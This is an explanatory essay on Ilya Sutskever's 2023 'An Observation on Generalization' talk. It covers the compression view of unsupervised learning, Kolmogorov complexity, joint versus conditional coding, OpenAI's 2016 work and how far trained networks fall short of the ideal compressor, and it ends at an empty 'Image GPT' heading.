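# Ilya Sutskever's compression theory of unsupervised learning and its place in OpenAI's early thinking

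## The question Sutskever asked and OpenAI's early work on it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a talk called "An Observation on Generalization" on 14 August 2023 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California. He argued that training a neural network on unlabelled data helps it with other tasks because a good compressor of the unlabelled data and the task data together must exploit the structure they share. He said this thinking went back to results that OpenAI had in 2016, which had changed his view of unsupervised learning.

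The talk was part of a week-long workshop on large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. It was scheduled for an hour on the opening afternoon, according to the programme in Nuit Blanche (2023), a research blog. Sutskever said he could not discuss much of OpenAI's technical work. He had also recently moved all his own research to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had nothing ready to show from it. Another speaker, Bob Carpenter (2023), in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*, called the talk "adversarial" and recalled that it was the only one with standing room only. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* links the choice of an old topic to the company's growing secrecy. The talk is therefore good evidence of how Sutskever thinks but much weaker evidence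 of how OpenAI built GPT-4.

### Learning with and without labels

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers little by little so that the network's error on some dataset falls. In supervised learning each example comes with the right answer, which a person has usually supplied: a photograph and the word "dog", or a recording and its transcript. Sutskever began here because mathematicians can state a condition under which supervised learning must succeed. In its standard form, for a class of N possible functions and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

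test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof is short. For any single function, the chance that a random sample of n examples makes it look much better than it is shrinks exponentially with n, and adding up these chances over all N functions gives the bound. A network whose parameters take up b bits can represent at most 2^b functions, so ln N is at most 0.69b. The guarantee is therefore useful when there are many more training examples than bits in the parameters. It also requires the test examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

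Sutskever called supervised learning well understood "comparatively speaking", and AlexNet shows why the qualification is needed. This image classifier, which he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. It worked on new pictures even though the bound gave no assurance that it would.

Unsupervised learning is learning from data without human-supplied labels. The training objective comes from the data itself, such as predicting the next word of a text or removing noise that was added to an image. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a modern language model, works this way. Developers then want to use the network for other tasks, such as answering questions or telling favourable reviews from hostile ones.

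Sutskever started from the puzzle of why optimising one objective in unsupervised learning should help with a different one that the researcher cares about, which the supervised learning theorem doesn't explain. Under the theorem's conditions, a network that predicts pixels with low error will also predict the pixels of new images from the same source, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can tell a dog from a cat. Researchers had been trying unsupervised methods since the 1980s, when the Boltzmann machine learned without labels, but the results at small scale were disappointing. By 2023 the approach clearly worked, and Sutskever said he had never seen a satisfying mathematical explanation of why.

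Sutskever objected to the explanation that unsupervised learning works because the network learns the structure of its data and that structure is useful. His counterexample was the uniform distribution, in which every possible string is equally likely. It has no structure to find, so every unsupervised method fails on it. There can therefore be no general guarantee that unlabelled data will help. He called the large unlabelled dataset X and the data for the task of interest Y, and he wanted a guarantee that a method extracts all the help X contains for Y, even if there is none.

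### Why prediction is compression

His answer relies on the equivalence, long known to information theorists, between predicting data and compressing it. Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible next character of a text. An encoder can then use few bits for the characters the model rated likely and more for the others. An outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a character with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10.

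Arithmetic coding is the usual way to reach these lengths. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual first character, divides that piece in the same way for the second, and continues to the end of the file. After three characters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining piece has width 1/64, and specifying a number inside it takes about 6 bits. The receiver runs the same model and recovers the text exactly by checking which piece the number falls in at each step. The overhead beyond −log₂ p is so small that *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022), a paper on compression with generative models, omits it from the calculation.

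Pretraining a language model reduces its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. If the logarithm is in base 2, the log loss summed over a file is the length of the compressed file in bits. A million characters at 8 bits each take up a megabyte. A model with an average log loss of 1 bit per character compresses them to 125 kilobytes, and any further fall in the loss shortens the file in proportion.

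A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If it encodes a string in L bits, it implicitly assigns that string a probability of 2^−L, so even an ordinary zip program contains a predictor of text, though a poor one. Sutskever used "compression" and "prediction" interchangeably. He preferred to speak of compression because he found the argument more intuitive that way, though he admitted he did not know why.

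Log loss measures the length of the encoded data but not the length of the model. The receiver needs both to recover the data, so the file's full size is their sum.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is the limiting case of this accounting. For a dataset X, it is written K(X) and is the length of the shortest program that outputs X. For example, each digit appears about a tenth of the time in the first million digits of pi, so a compressor that uses only digit frequencies needs about 3.3 bits per digit, or about 415 kilobytes in total. A program of a few hundred characters can calculate the same digits from a formula, so K of that file is at most a few thousand bits. The choice of programming language matters little, since a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length.

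No program can compute K(X) for every X. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That second program would be far shorter than a million bits, but by definition no program that short can output the string. Trying all short programs in turn does not work either, because some of them run forever and no general test separates these from the ones that are merely slow. It is always possible to find an upper bound, however, because K(X) is no greater than the length of any program that outputs X.

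Most of these ideas are older than deep learning. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy of the source, which is the log loss of a perfect predictor. Three years later he had people guess the next letter in English texts, and from their guesses he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff developed a theory of prediction that favors short programs. It predicts how data will continue by considering every program whose output begins with the data so far and giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. In 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

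Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length (1978) is a version that statisticians can use in practice. They choose the candidate model that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a written exposition of Sutskever's talk, the blogger yegonkim explains that with few examples the length of the model dominates this sum, so a simple model wins. As the number of examples grows, the prediction errors come to dominate, and a longer model can reduce the total. In a note from December 2025, yegonkim judges that the talk's theory is the usual Solomonoff induction, with the two datasets together as the observations, and that Sutskever reaches it in a needlessly complicated way.

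In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set up the Hutter Prize, a contest based on the link between compression and intelligence. Entrants have to compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia, originally 100 million characters long, without losing any of it. The premise is that doing this very well requires software that in some sense understands the text, so a new record is a step towards AI. The decompressor counts towards the size of the entry, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole extract inside it and submit an empty file. This rule also puts large neural networks at a disadvantage, since a model with a billion parameters would normally take up more space than the original extract.

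### What OpenAI wrote in its first year

Unsupervised learning was on OpenAI's agenda before the organisation launched. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) that he wrote down a three-point technical plan in November 2015: solve reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), solve unsupervised learning, and gradually learn more complicated things. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a 2026 podcast page, traces the plan to an offsite in Napa and adds that OpenAI has followed it for a decade.

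An email exchange from the time fits these recollections. On 19 February 2016 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, wrote to Sutskever that linking a large number of deep networks sounded like at least a key part of the right approach. Sutskever replied that other problems remained, naming unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using what a system has learned on one task for another) and lifetime learning. He wrote, "We lack key ideas", and said big computing clusters were very worth having but less important than ideas. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he thought he already had the missing idea for unsupervised learning. OpenAI (2024) published the emails during its legal dispute with Musk.

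Compression appears four months later, in OpenAI's June 2016 post *Generative models*. A generative model learns to produce data like the data it trained on. The post's example is the ImageNet collection of 1.2 million images, which take up about 200GB at 256 by 256 pixels. A typical network of the day had about 100 million parameters, so it "has to (lossily) compress" the 200GB into 100MB of weights. Because the network cannot store the pictures, training pushes it to find regularities in them: that neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour, that the world contains edges and blobs, and perhaps in time that it contains particular kinds of object in likely arrangements.

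This is a different kind of compression from the one in the 2023 theory. In the post, the weights are the compressed object, and nobody could recover the 1.2 million images from them. In the theory, the compressed size is the length of an exact code, which contains the model and every correction the receiver needs to restore the data. If a model could encode each 8-bit colour value in 3 bits (an invented figure), the exact code for 200GB of pixels would come to 75GB, and the 100MB of weights would be little more than a thousandth of it.

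The two accounts also differ on how large a network should be. In the 2016 post, a network is pushed to find structure because it is much smaller than its data, which is, if anything, a reason to prefer small networks. Under the exact count, a bigger network is better whenever it saves more bits on the data than its extra parameters take to describe. In the talk, Sutskever suggested that people like big networks because they come closer to the ideal compressor.

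Sutskever's 2016 slides, *Recent Progress in Generative Modeling*, do not mention compression. They list three families of generative model and give most of the space to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and a second tries to tell it from real data. Autoregressive models, which predict data one piece at a time and later included the GPT series, get little more than a line in a list. The emphasis is striking because an adversarial network's generator produces images without assigning them probabilities, so it has no log loss and therefore no code length. The slides also note that without a cost function it is hard to tell whether training is making progress.

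The adversarial work showed that unlabelled data could help with a labelled task. With 50 labelled examples of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, an ensemble of ten models got 1.4% of the test digits wrong. The slides also list transfer learning and "really good feature learning" as speculative applications of generative models.

*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, November 2016), which Sutskever co-authored, does use exact code lengths. It studies models that form a short summary of an image and then generate the image from the summary. Such a model can be read as a two-part code that sends the summary, then whatever the summary leaves undetermined. Bits-back coding, for which the paper cites Hinton and van Camp (1993), recovers some bits that this scheme would otherwise waste. With that correction, the expected code length is exactly the loss that training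 minimises. This explains a known failure in which training leaves the summary empty. If the generating half of the model can predict the pixels well enough without the summary, using the summary only lengthens the code.

Chen and colleagues drew a conclusion that is hard to square with the later theory. They wrote that the training objective is "often completely disconnected from the goal of learning a good representation", because two models can fit the data equally well and have entirely different internal representations. They deliberately weakened the decoder, the half of the model that generates data, so that the representation had to capture overall shape but left out texture. They allowed that the inner workings of a plain autoregressive model might conceivably be useful, and OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" showed the following year that they could be.

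The email, the post and the slides do not contain the argument from joint compression, and the code-length analysis in the November paper covers only one dataset, with no second one for it to help. The 2016 date therefore rests on what Sutskever said in 2023, in the talk and in a March interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In the interview, which survives as the edited transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called "unsupervised learning through compression" the first of two big ideas at the start of OpenAI, with reinforcement learning as the second, and said that he had really believed good compression would lead to unsupervised learning. The pairing matches Brockman's plan, and the 2016 post and paper make it plausible that people at OpenAI were thinking about compression then.

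It is harder to say how much of the 2023 argument Sutskever had by then. In a July 2017 email, another of those OpenAI released, he still listed how to use a system's understanding of "thing A" to learn "thing B" among the missing key ideas. His example was teaching a system to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems. But he was asking for a working method, and he could have had a theoretical reason to expect such transfer without yet knowing how to produce it.

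## The argument from joint compression

Sutskever's argument starts with supervised learning and ends with the advice to compress all the data together. An invented example can illustrate the whole argument. X is a large body of English text, and Y is 10,000 letters of other English text encrypted with a substitution cipher, which always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. The key is one of the 26! possible orderings of the alphabet, so writing it down takes log₂(26!) bits, or about 88.

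### Learning the cipher with and without labels

The problem is easy with labels. Suppose each of 10,000 randomly drawn cipher letters comes with its true letter. The candidate functions are the keys, and the natural logarithm of their number is about 61. The bound for supervised learning then gives 99% confidence that no key's error rate on new letters from the same source exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than 5.7 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

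Sutskever liked this version of the theorem because it only requires counting functions. Textbooks often instead use the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. He said the VC dimension's only purpose was to handle parameters of infinite precision, which no computer has.

A small gap is not enough for success, because the training error may itself be high. If the cipher really scrambled letters in pairs, every single-letter key would do badly on the training examples and the theorem would still hold. Sutskever's claim that learning must succeed applies once someone has found a function with low training error. The bound also gives no reason to prefer one class of functions over another of the same size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes two classes of 361 functions each, for which the bound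 is identical. Each class contains a function that fits the same three observations exactly, but the two functions disagree about other points.

Without the labels, a codebreaker can still solve the cipher by looking for the key that makes Y read like English. Sutskever presented this as a case of distribution matching, in which X and Y have no known correspondence and the task is to find a function f such that f(X) has the same distribution as Y. He said he came across the idea independently in 2015, and that it has to work in the same sense that supervised learning does.

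*Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2015), written that year while Sutskever was at Google, makes a more cautious claim. It starts with speech recognition, where one can judge whether transcripts are plausible English without knowing what the speakers said. A function f that gets every case right must also produce the right distribution of outputs, so requiring the distributions to match never excludes the correct function, but it may not exclude wrong ones. If f is flexible enough, it can map any distribution onto any other, and if there are only a few possible outputs, matching their distribution gives little information about f. The method works best when both datasets have long-range structure that f cannot alter, as with a cipher that replaces letters one at a time. *Alice* (2025), a neural network for solving such ciphers, restricts f in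 this way with an output layer that allows only one-to-one mappings.

Sutskever and colleagues tested the idea on ciphers. They took two bodies of text with the same statistics, gave each its own random numbering of the symbols, and trained a pair of networks with shared inner layers. The networks recovered the whole mapping in fewer than 10,000 updates, both for characters and for the 1,000 most frequent words. The researchers noted that the task was not difficult, since comparing frequencies would also solve it. When they used English and Spanish books instead, the method failed to pair words with similar meanings. In another experiment, they trained a classifier of handwritten digits to match the statistics of a long sequence of labels. Matching alone did not produce an accurate classifier. The error was 72% when they added two labelled digits and 4.7% when they added four.

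The 2015 paper also contains an early form of the joint compression argument. It proposes a model that generates both datasets from one shared hidden variable and minimises the sum of their two log losses. The authors reasoned that if the parts specific to each dataset have limited capacity, the common structure will end up in the shared part, because storing a language model twice would waste capacity. They had trouble getting sensible results from this model, so they used the paired networks instead. Still, this early version of the argument makes Sutskever's 2016 date for the compression theory more plausible. The paper lacks the later confidence in ordinary prediction. It says density modelling, which includes next-word prediction, has a poor record because such objectives "have no knowledge of the supervised tasks".

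### Compressing two files together

In the thought experiment on what he called his most important slide, Sutskever concatenates X and Y and gives them to a very good compressor. In the cipher example, suppose X alone compresses to 2,000,000 bits and Y alone to 35,000, or 3.5 bits per letter. A compressor given only Y must learn the statistics of the enciphered language from 10,000 letters. One that is also given X can learn the statistics of English from X and store the key. If this reduces the text of Y to 2 bits per letter, Y takes 20,000 bits plus 88 for the key. The saving of 1.5 bits per letter offsets the size of the key within about 60 letters.

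The two files together then take 2,020,088 bits, compared with 2,035,000 apart. For a good compressor C, Sutskever's inequality is

|C(X and Y together)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

and the difference, here 14,912 bits, measures the structure that the files share. Information theorists call its ideal value the algorithmic mutual information. Distribution matching becomes a special case, since the function relating the two files is part of the shortest joint description whenever it saves more bits than it costs.

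The inequality can fail for a poor compressor. A compressor that fits a single table of letter frequencies to the whole file would do worse on the English and the cipher text together than separately, because their common letters differ. So Sutskever claimed the inequality only for compressors that are good enough, and he offered it as an intuition before turning to the formal version.

That version depends on regret, which is how many more bits a method uses than the best possible method would. The task is to compress Y while consulting X freely. If the best possible method needs 20,088 bits, a method that needs 21,000 has a regret of 912. If X is replaced with random noise, the best achievable figure goes back to 35,000, and a method that reaches it has no regret even though X was useless. Sutskever used this reasoning to deal with the uniform distribution, his counterexample to the usual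 explanation of unsupervised learning. According to the note-taking service Coconote's machine transcript of the talk, he said that a person with a low-regret method can think, "I've done the best job at benefiting from my unlabeled data".

Sutskever said that compression puts unsupervised learning "on par with supervised learning", but the two guarantees differ. The supervised bound limits the error on new examples once the training error is known. A method can have low regret whether it needs 20,088 bits or 35,000 to encode Y, because regret only compares it with other methods.

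### The best compressor can imitate the others

Regret requires a definition of the best possible method, and Kolmogorov complexity supplies one. *Ilya Sutskever*, a blog post that reproduces the slides, gives the central inequality, which holds for every computable compressor C:

K(X) < |C(X)| + K(C) + O(1)

Sutskever called the proof the simulation argument. A decompression program followed by the compressed file forms a program that outputs X, so the shortest program for X cannot be longer than this one. The last term is a constant that covers the instructions joining the two parts. However large X is, no other compressor's output can be shorter than the ideal compressor's by more than about the length of that other compressor's program.

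For a neural network, that program need not contain the trained weights. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) describes a scheme called prequential coding. The sender trains a model on the first item of data, uses it to encode the second, retrains on both, encodes the third, and so on. The receiver decodes each item and repeats the same training, so both always have the same model. The total length of the encoded data plus the length of the learning algorithm is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (Wan, 2025) applies the scheme to language models, where the two sides need to share only the training code and the random seeds in advance. The training code is short even if the network is huge, but the early items take many bits to encode because the model has barely learned anything by then.

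Program length does matter when there is little data. Suppose a rival has a detailed model of English built in and can encode Y in 20,088 bits without seeing X, but its program takes 200,000 bits. The inequality then puts K(Y) below about 220,000 bits, which is a useless bound because anyone can store the file in 35,000. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss how these supposed constants become large in comparisons with specialised methods. They address the problem by giving the ideal predictor access to all the information its user already has. They prove that a rival can then do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the user lacks. In the cipher example, the user already has X, which contains the statistics of English, so a rival no longer gains much from having them built in.

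Sutskever's next step has the same effect. K(Y|X), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it may read X, and the simulation argument carries over:

K(Y|X) < |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + O(1)

In the example, the program gathers statistics from X, applies the 88-bit key and uses 20,000 bits to specify the letters that the statistics don't determine. The figures exclude the short instructions for gathering the statistics. If X included the original text of Y, the program would need little more than 100 bits, for the key and the location of the passage. If X were noise, K(Y|X) would about equal K(Y).

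The slides stress that the condition is a whole dataset. An image classifier conditions on one picture when it predicts a label, but the program here can use every unlabelled picture in X. The blogger Yegon Kim works through a case where X is the ImageNet photographs and Y is CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images in ten categories. The program pretrains a network on X, adds a small classifier and corrects the labels it gets wrong. Most of the network's weights add nothing to the program's length, because the program can recompute them from X.

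Sutskever called K(Y|X) "definitionally the solution to unsupervised learning". This description is fair if the number of bits saved on Y is the right measure of how much X helps. The simulation argument shows that one ideal method does nearly as well on this measure as any computable method, but it gives no independent reason to adopt the measure.

### From the conditional to the joint code

Sutskever saw a practical obstacle. Engineers can fit a network to a huge dataset, but in 2023 they had no truly good way to condition on one. He therefore replaced K(Y|X) with the complexity of the two files together, using a rule that Wan credits to Zvonkin and Levin (1970):

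K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log K(X,Y))

One direction is easy to prove. A program for X followed by a program that turns X into Y outputs both files, and a few extra bits mark where the first program ends. The joint complexity is therefore at most the sum, up to the logarithmic term.

The other direction is harder to prove, and Sutskever left it out of the talk. Let m = K(X,Y). Running all programs of up to m bits side by side eventually produces every pair of files whose joint complexity is at most m, and there are fewer than 2^(m+1) such pairs. Suppose X belongs to about 2^k of them. Anyone who has X can then specify Y by its place in the list of X's partners, which takes about k bits. Only about 2^(m−k+1) files can have that many partners, so specifying X takes about m − k bits. The two descriptions together take about m bits, plus a term of order log m for stating m and k. In the cipher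 example log₂ m is about 21, so this extra term is small.

The rule also makes the saving symmetric, since having X shortens the compressed form of Y by as many bits as having Y shortens that of X. But 14,912 bits is 43% of Y's compressed length alone and only 0.75% of X's. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) uses a related, asymmetric measure of the distance from one learning task to another. In its experiments, this distance correlated with how easily a pretrained model adapted to the new task.

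Because K(X) does not depend on the method, a program that exactly minimises the joint length also gets the full benefit of X for compressing Y. Sutskever concluded that compressing everything together would be "just as good as using your conditional compressor". Joint compression also matches ordinary training, where adding Y to the training data adds its log loss to the total being minimised, although a full count would include the bits needed to describe the parameters. Kim's slides *An Observation on Generalization* (2024) summarise the advice as "Just compress everything".

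No real compressor reaches the exact minimum. One that comes within 1% of the 2,020,088-bit minimum could use up to about 20,200 extra bits, which is more than the 20,088 bits Y should need. The table shows how little one can infer about Y from the joint total when the compressor handles X perfectly.

| How the compressor treats Y | Bits for Y | Bits for X and Y | Excess over the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
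| Uses the statistics of X and the key | 20,088 | 2,020,088 | none |
| Ignores X | 35,000 | 2,035,000 | 0.74% |
| Treats Y as random letters | 47,004 | 2,047,004 | 1.33% |

A compressor that learns nothing from X about Y passes the 1% test. To guarantee that the waste on Y is below 1% of the bits Y itself needs, the joint code would have to be within about 0.01% of the optimum, and that margin shrinks as X grows. This is a worst case, and a compressor that spread its 1% waste evenly would encode Y in about 20,290 bits, which is an excellent result. But the sum rule gives no reason to expect an even spread, so support for that assumption has to come from evidence about how trained networks behave.

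*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) proves a related result for a single sequence, using fair coin flips. A model that gives heads a probability of 55% needs on average only 0.7% more bits than the correct model. A rule that accepts any model whose total bit count is within 1% of the shortest can therefore keep choosing the biased model, whose forecast for the next flip stays wrong by five percentage points however long the sequence gets.

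### Whether the detour is necessary

According to yegonkim, the talk's use of K(Y|X) is a needless complication. If the two datasets together are the observations, K(X,Y) is the natural objective from the start, and reaching it through K(Y|X) is "a bit backwards".

This seems right for an ideal predictor, which can read X and then Y as one long sequence and apply what it learned from X without being told to. The conditional quantity is still needed to express how much it gains. Chernov and Hutter (2005), in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider a sequence that repeats one complicated image. The older bound on the ideal predictor's errors depends on the complexity of the whole source. For a random-looking colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, it allows about 6.3 million errors, although any sensible method would predict the same image again after seeing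 it a few times. Chernov and Hutter's bound for predictions made after seeing x uses the complexity of the source given x, plus a term that grows at most logarithmically with the length of x. After one image, it allows only a small, constant number of errors.

The case for the detour is stronger with imperfect compressors. In the joint total, the difference between the first two rows of the table is too small to detect without a very precise measurement. Measured on Y alone, the same difference is 74%. Kim's original post similarly argued for keeping K(Y|X) because the purpose of unsupervised learning is to find a good hypothesis about Y. I think it is reasonable to minimise K(X,Y) and then check K(Y|X).

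A good score on K(Y|X) means a short code, which does not guarantee accurate predictions. Code length and accuracy are closely related when the code covers only the labels. A label takes more than 1 bit if the model gave it a probability below one half, so if 1,000 labels take 50 bits in total, fewer than 50 of them can have had a probability that low. But a labelled dataset also contains its inputs. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits and its label at most 3.3, so a compressor could greatly shorten the total code by modelling textures better without getting any better at naming the object. yegonkim therefore reads Y as the labels given the inputs, a distinction that Sutskever skipped. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task at a chosen level of performance, with Kolmogorov complexity as a special case.

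The theorem also does not address a network's internal representations, the difficulty that Chen and colleagues raised in 2016. Sutskever acknowledged near the end of the talk that his theory does not explain why a simple linear classifier can so often identify an image's category from a network's activations.

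## From the ideal compressor to trained neural networks

Nobody can run the ideal compressor, so the theory applies to real systems only if training a neural network does roughly the same job. Sutskever's case for this begins with the training objective. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, chooses the parameters θ under which the training data is most probable. That is the same as minimising the summed log loss, and a complete code for X and Y has length

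L(θ) + Σ −log₂ p(x | θ) + Σ −log₂ p(y | θ)

where the sums cover the items in X and in Y, and L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the parameters. Ordinary training leaves out L(θ). Sutskever added the condition that the network must not overfit, and the formula shows why. A network can bring its log loss close to zero by memorising the data, but then the data sits in the weights and L(θ) has grown to match.

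Sutskever then argued that training a neural network is a search for a good program. In his account, the network is a circuit, a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and its parameters are the program. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) searches over programs by making many small changes to the parameters that each lower the loss. In the machine transcript *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, he calls the result "our miniature Kolmogorov compressor" and suggests that larger networks have less and less regret.

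He also used the simulation argument to explain why researchers find it hard to improve on existing network designs. The old design can usually simulate the new one. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, was an exception. The recurrent networks before it had to fit all their earlier input into a hidden state of limited size. He thought a recurrent network with a very large hidden state might do as well as a transformer.

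A large network can imitate a small one by leaving its extra parts unused, so its best possible parameters fit the training data at least as well. But this doesn't guarantee that SGD will find those parameters, or that the better fit will save enough bits to offset those needed to describe them.

### Paying for the model

The simplest way to count the model toward the compressed size is to add the size of its weights. Suppose a network has 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 14 GB, and encodes 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at 2.5 bits per token. The encoded text takes 625 GB, so the weights add only about 2%. If the same network compressed 1 GB of Wikipedia, its weights alone would be 14 times the size of the original file.

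The alternative is prequential coding, in which the decoder repeats the learning. Tommy He (2026) used it in *tufazip* to compress the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia file into 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder and the stored weights. That is about 0.84 bits per character if each character takes one byte. The program uses a transformer with 163 million parameters, which would take up 326 MB at 16 bits each, about three times the size of the finished file. It instead stores a smaller pretrained model with 34 million parameters, compressed to 4.33 MB. The decoder copies that model's two layers to make twelve, which then learn separately as it recovers the text, so the file doesn't need to contain what they learn. The size of the file depends on how fast the network learns as well as how good it becomes, so two networks with the same final loss can produce files of different lengths.

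In September 2026 tufazip took second place on the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has run for more than twenty years. It was the highest-ranked entry to rely on a neural network alone for its predictions.

### Programs that SGD does not find

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A gigabyte of output from a cryptographic random-number generator has a complexity of perhaps a few thousand bits, since a short program and a 256-bit seed can reproduce it. If the generator is secure, no practical method can compress the output without the seed, and a network would learn nothing from it.

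Practical compressors also fail on much simpler data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), gives the example of the binary numbers written in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A few lines of code can print this sequence, but LZ78, a standard compression algorithm, doesn't compress it in the long run. This happens even though LZ78 provably approaches the best possible compression rate on any source whose statistics are stable.

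Regret has a stricter limit. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that every computable predictor can have infinite regret against a rival that takes about the same time to run. The rival runs the predictor, then gives a high probability to whichever bit the predictor rated less likely. If a sequence always continues with that bit, the predictor needs at least 1 bit to encode each bit of data, so it compresses nothing, while the rival needs almost none. A trained network is a computable predictor whatever its size, so the claim that larger networks have less regret cannot hold for all data and has to be about the kinds of text and images that people collect.

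SGD can also miss programs that are both short and fast. A participant named Kaarel gives an example in the discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* Suppose each input is 100 bits long and its label is the XOR of a hidden subset of those bits, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Describing the subset takes at most 100 bits, and linear algebra can usually find it from slightly more than 100 examples. Neural networks struggle with this task because a guess that has most of the subset right still predicts the labels no better than chance, so SGD has no gradual improvement to follow.

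There is some evidence that networks nevertheless favour simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about wide feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction only. It shows that functions a much narrower network could also compute occupy a disproportionately large share of the wide network's possible parameter settings. A random choice among the settings that fit the data is therefore likely to produce such a function. The well-known theorems that neural networks can approximate any function are not evidence of this preference, Ebtekar and colleagues note, because even histograms have that property.

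Narrow networks are related to short programs, since a small network can encode a small circuit, but they aren't the same thing. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. They still see preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Some of it comes from other researchers, who trained networks only on the output of random programs and found that they learned to approximate that predictor. But Ebtekar and colleagues' own theorem assumes unlimited computing time, and they don't analyze the trade-off between time and data.

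### Data order and limited computing power

According to the forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a questioner at the talk raised another difference. The order of the data matters when training a neural network but not for Kolmogorov complexity. Judging by the notes in *Ilya Sutskever*, he accepted the point. He said the ideal compressor searches all programs from scratch, whereas SGD is a weak, incremental search in which early features get "baked in". According to the notes, he called the analogy "very clearly not universally applicable" but still useful for explaining where unsupervised learning comes from.

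The order of the data matters even without the peculiarities of SGD. Suppose a file contains two 1,000-bit prime numbers and their product. If the primes come first, a predictor needs about 2,000 bits for them and can then calculate the product without using more bits. If the product comes first, it takes about 2,000 bits because it looks random, and a predictor that cannot factor it needs hundreds more bits for the primes. The Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same in both orders, because the ideal compressor has unlimited time for factoring.

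*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Epiplexity is the structure that such an observer can learn from data, excluding whatever remains unpredictable to it, such as the output of a random-number generator. On this account, the order of the data affects how much there is to learn, and a deterministic computation can create new information. A model trained to maximise likelihood can end up with a more complex program than the one that generated its data. The paper recommends using epiplexity to choose and transform training data, which the principle "compress everything" does not explain how to do.

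The primes also show how Sutskever's step from conditional to joint compression can fail. Let X be the product and Y the two primes. An efficient compressor can store both in about 2,000 bits by keeping only the primes. X alone also takes about 2,000 bits, so adding Y appears to require no extra bits. But if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, nobody can compute Y from X in a reasonable time. The joint compressor has used the structure that X and Y share without providing a practical way to predict Y from X.

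Goldberg and colleagues explain that the sum rule behind Sutskever's step does not hold in general when programs must finish within a time limit. They write that it is "currently unclear" whether an efficient method for calculating the time-limited complexity of any string would yield one for the conditional version. The conditional problem may therefore be harder, but nobody has proved that it is.

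When Y is a label with few possible values, a joint compressor can serve as a classifier. The classifier appends each candidate label y to the input x, measures the total code length c(xy), and gives the label a probability proportional to 2^−c(xy). If an image takes 20,000 bits with the label "dog" and 20,003 with "cat", "dog" is eight times as probable. Goldberg and colleagues show that, on average, these predictions waste no more bits on the label than the compressor wastes on the image and label together.

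That guarantee is very weak unless the compressor is nearly perfect. With ten equally common categories, a label takes only 3.3 bits, but a compressor that wastes 0.1% on a 20,000-bit image wastes 20 bits. The 1% test showed the same difficulty, which here applies to algorithms with limited time. Getting a guarantee for the labels without first modelling the images almost perfectly is an open problem.

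The survey also describes a 2026 result by Hirahara and Nanashima that is closer to how language models work. They proved that an efficient algorithm can predict a source symbol by symbol if and only if the source has efficient prequential descriptions. In such a description, the code lengths of successive blocks, each given the blocks before it, add up to little more than the best possible total. The result holds only for a fixed level of accuracy, and Goldberg and colleagues say the theory does not yet give guarantees for large language models.

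### Image GPT

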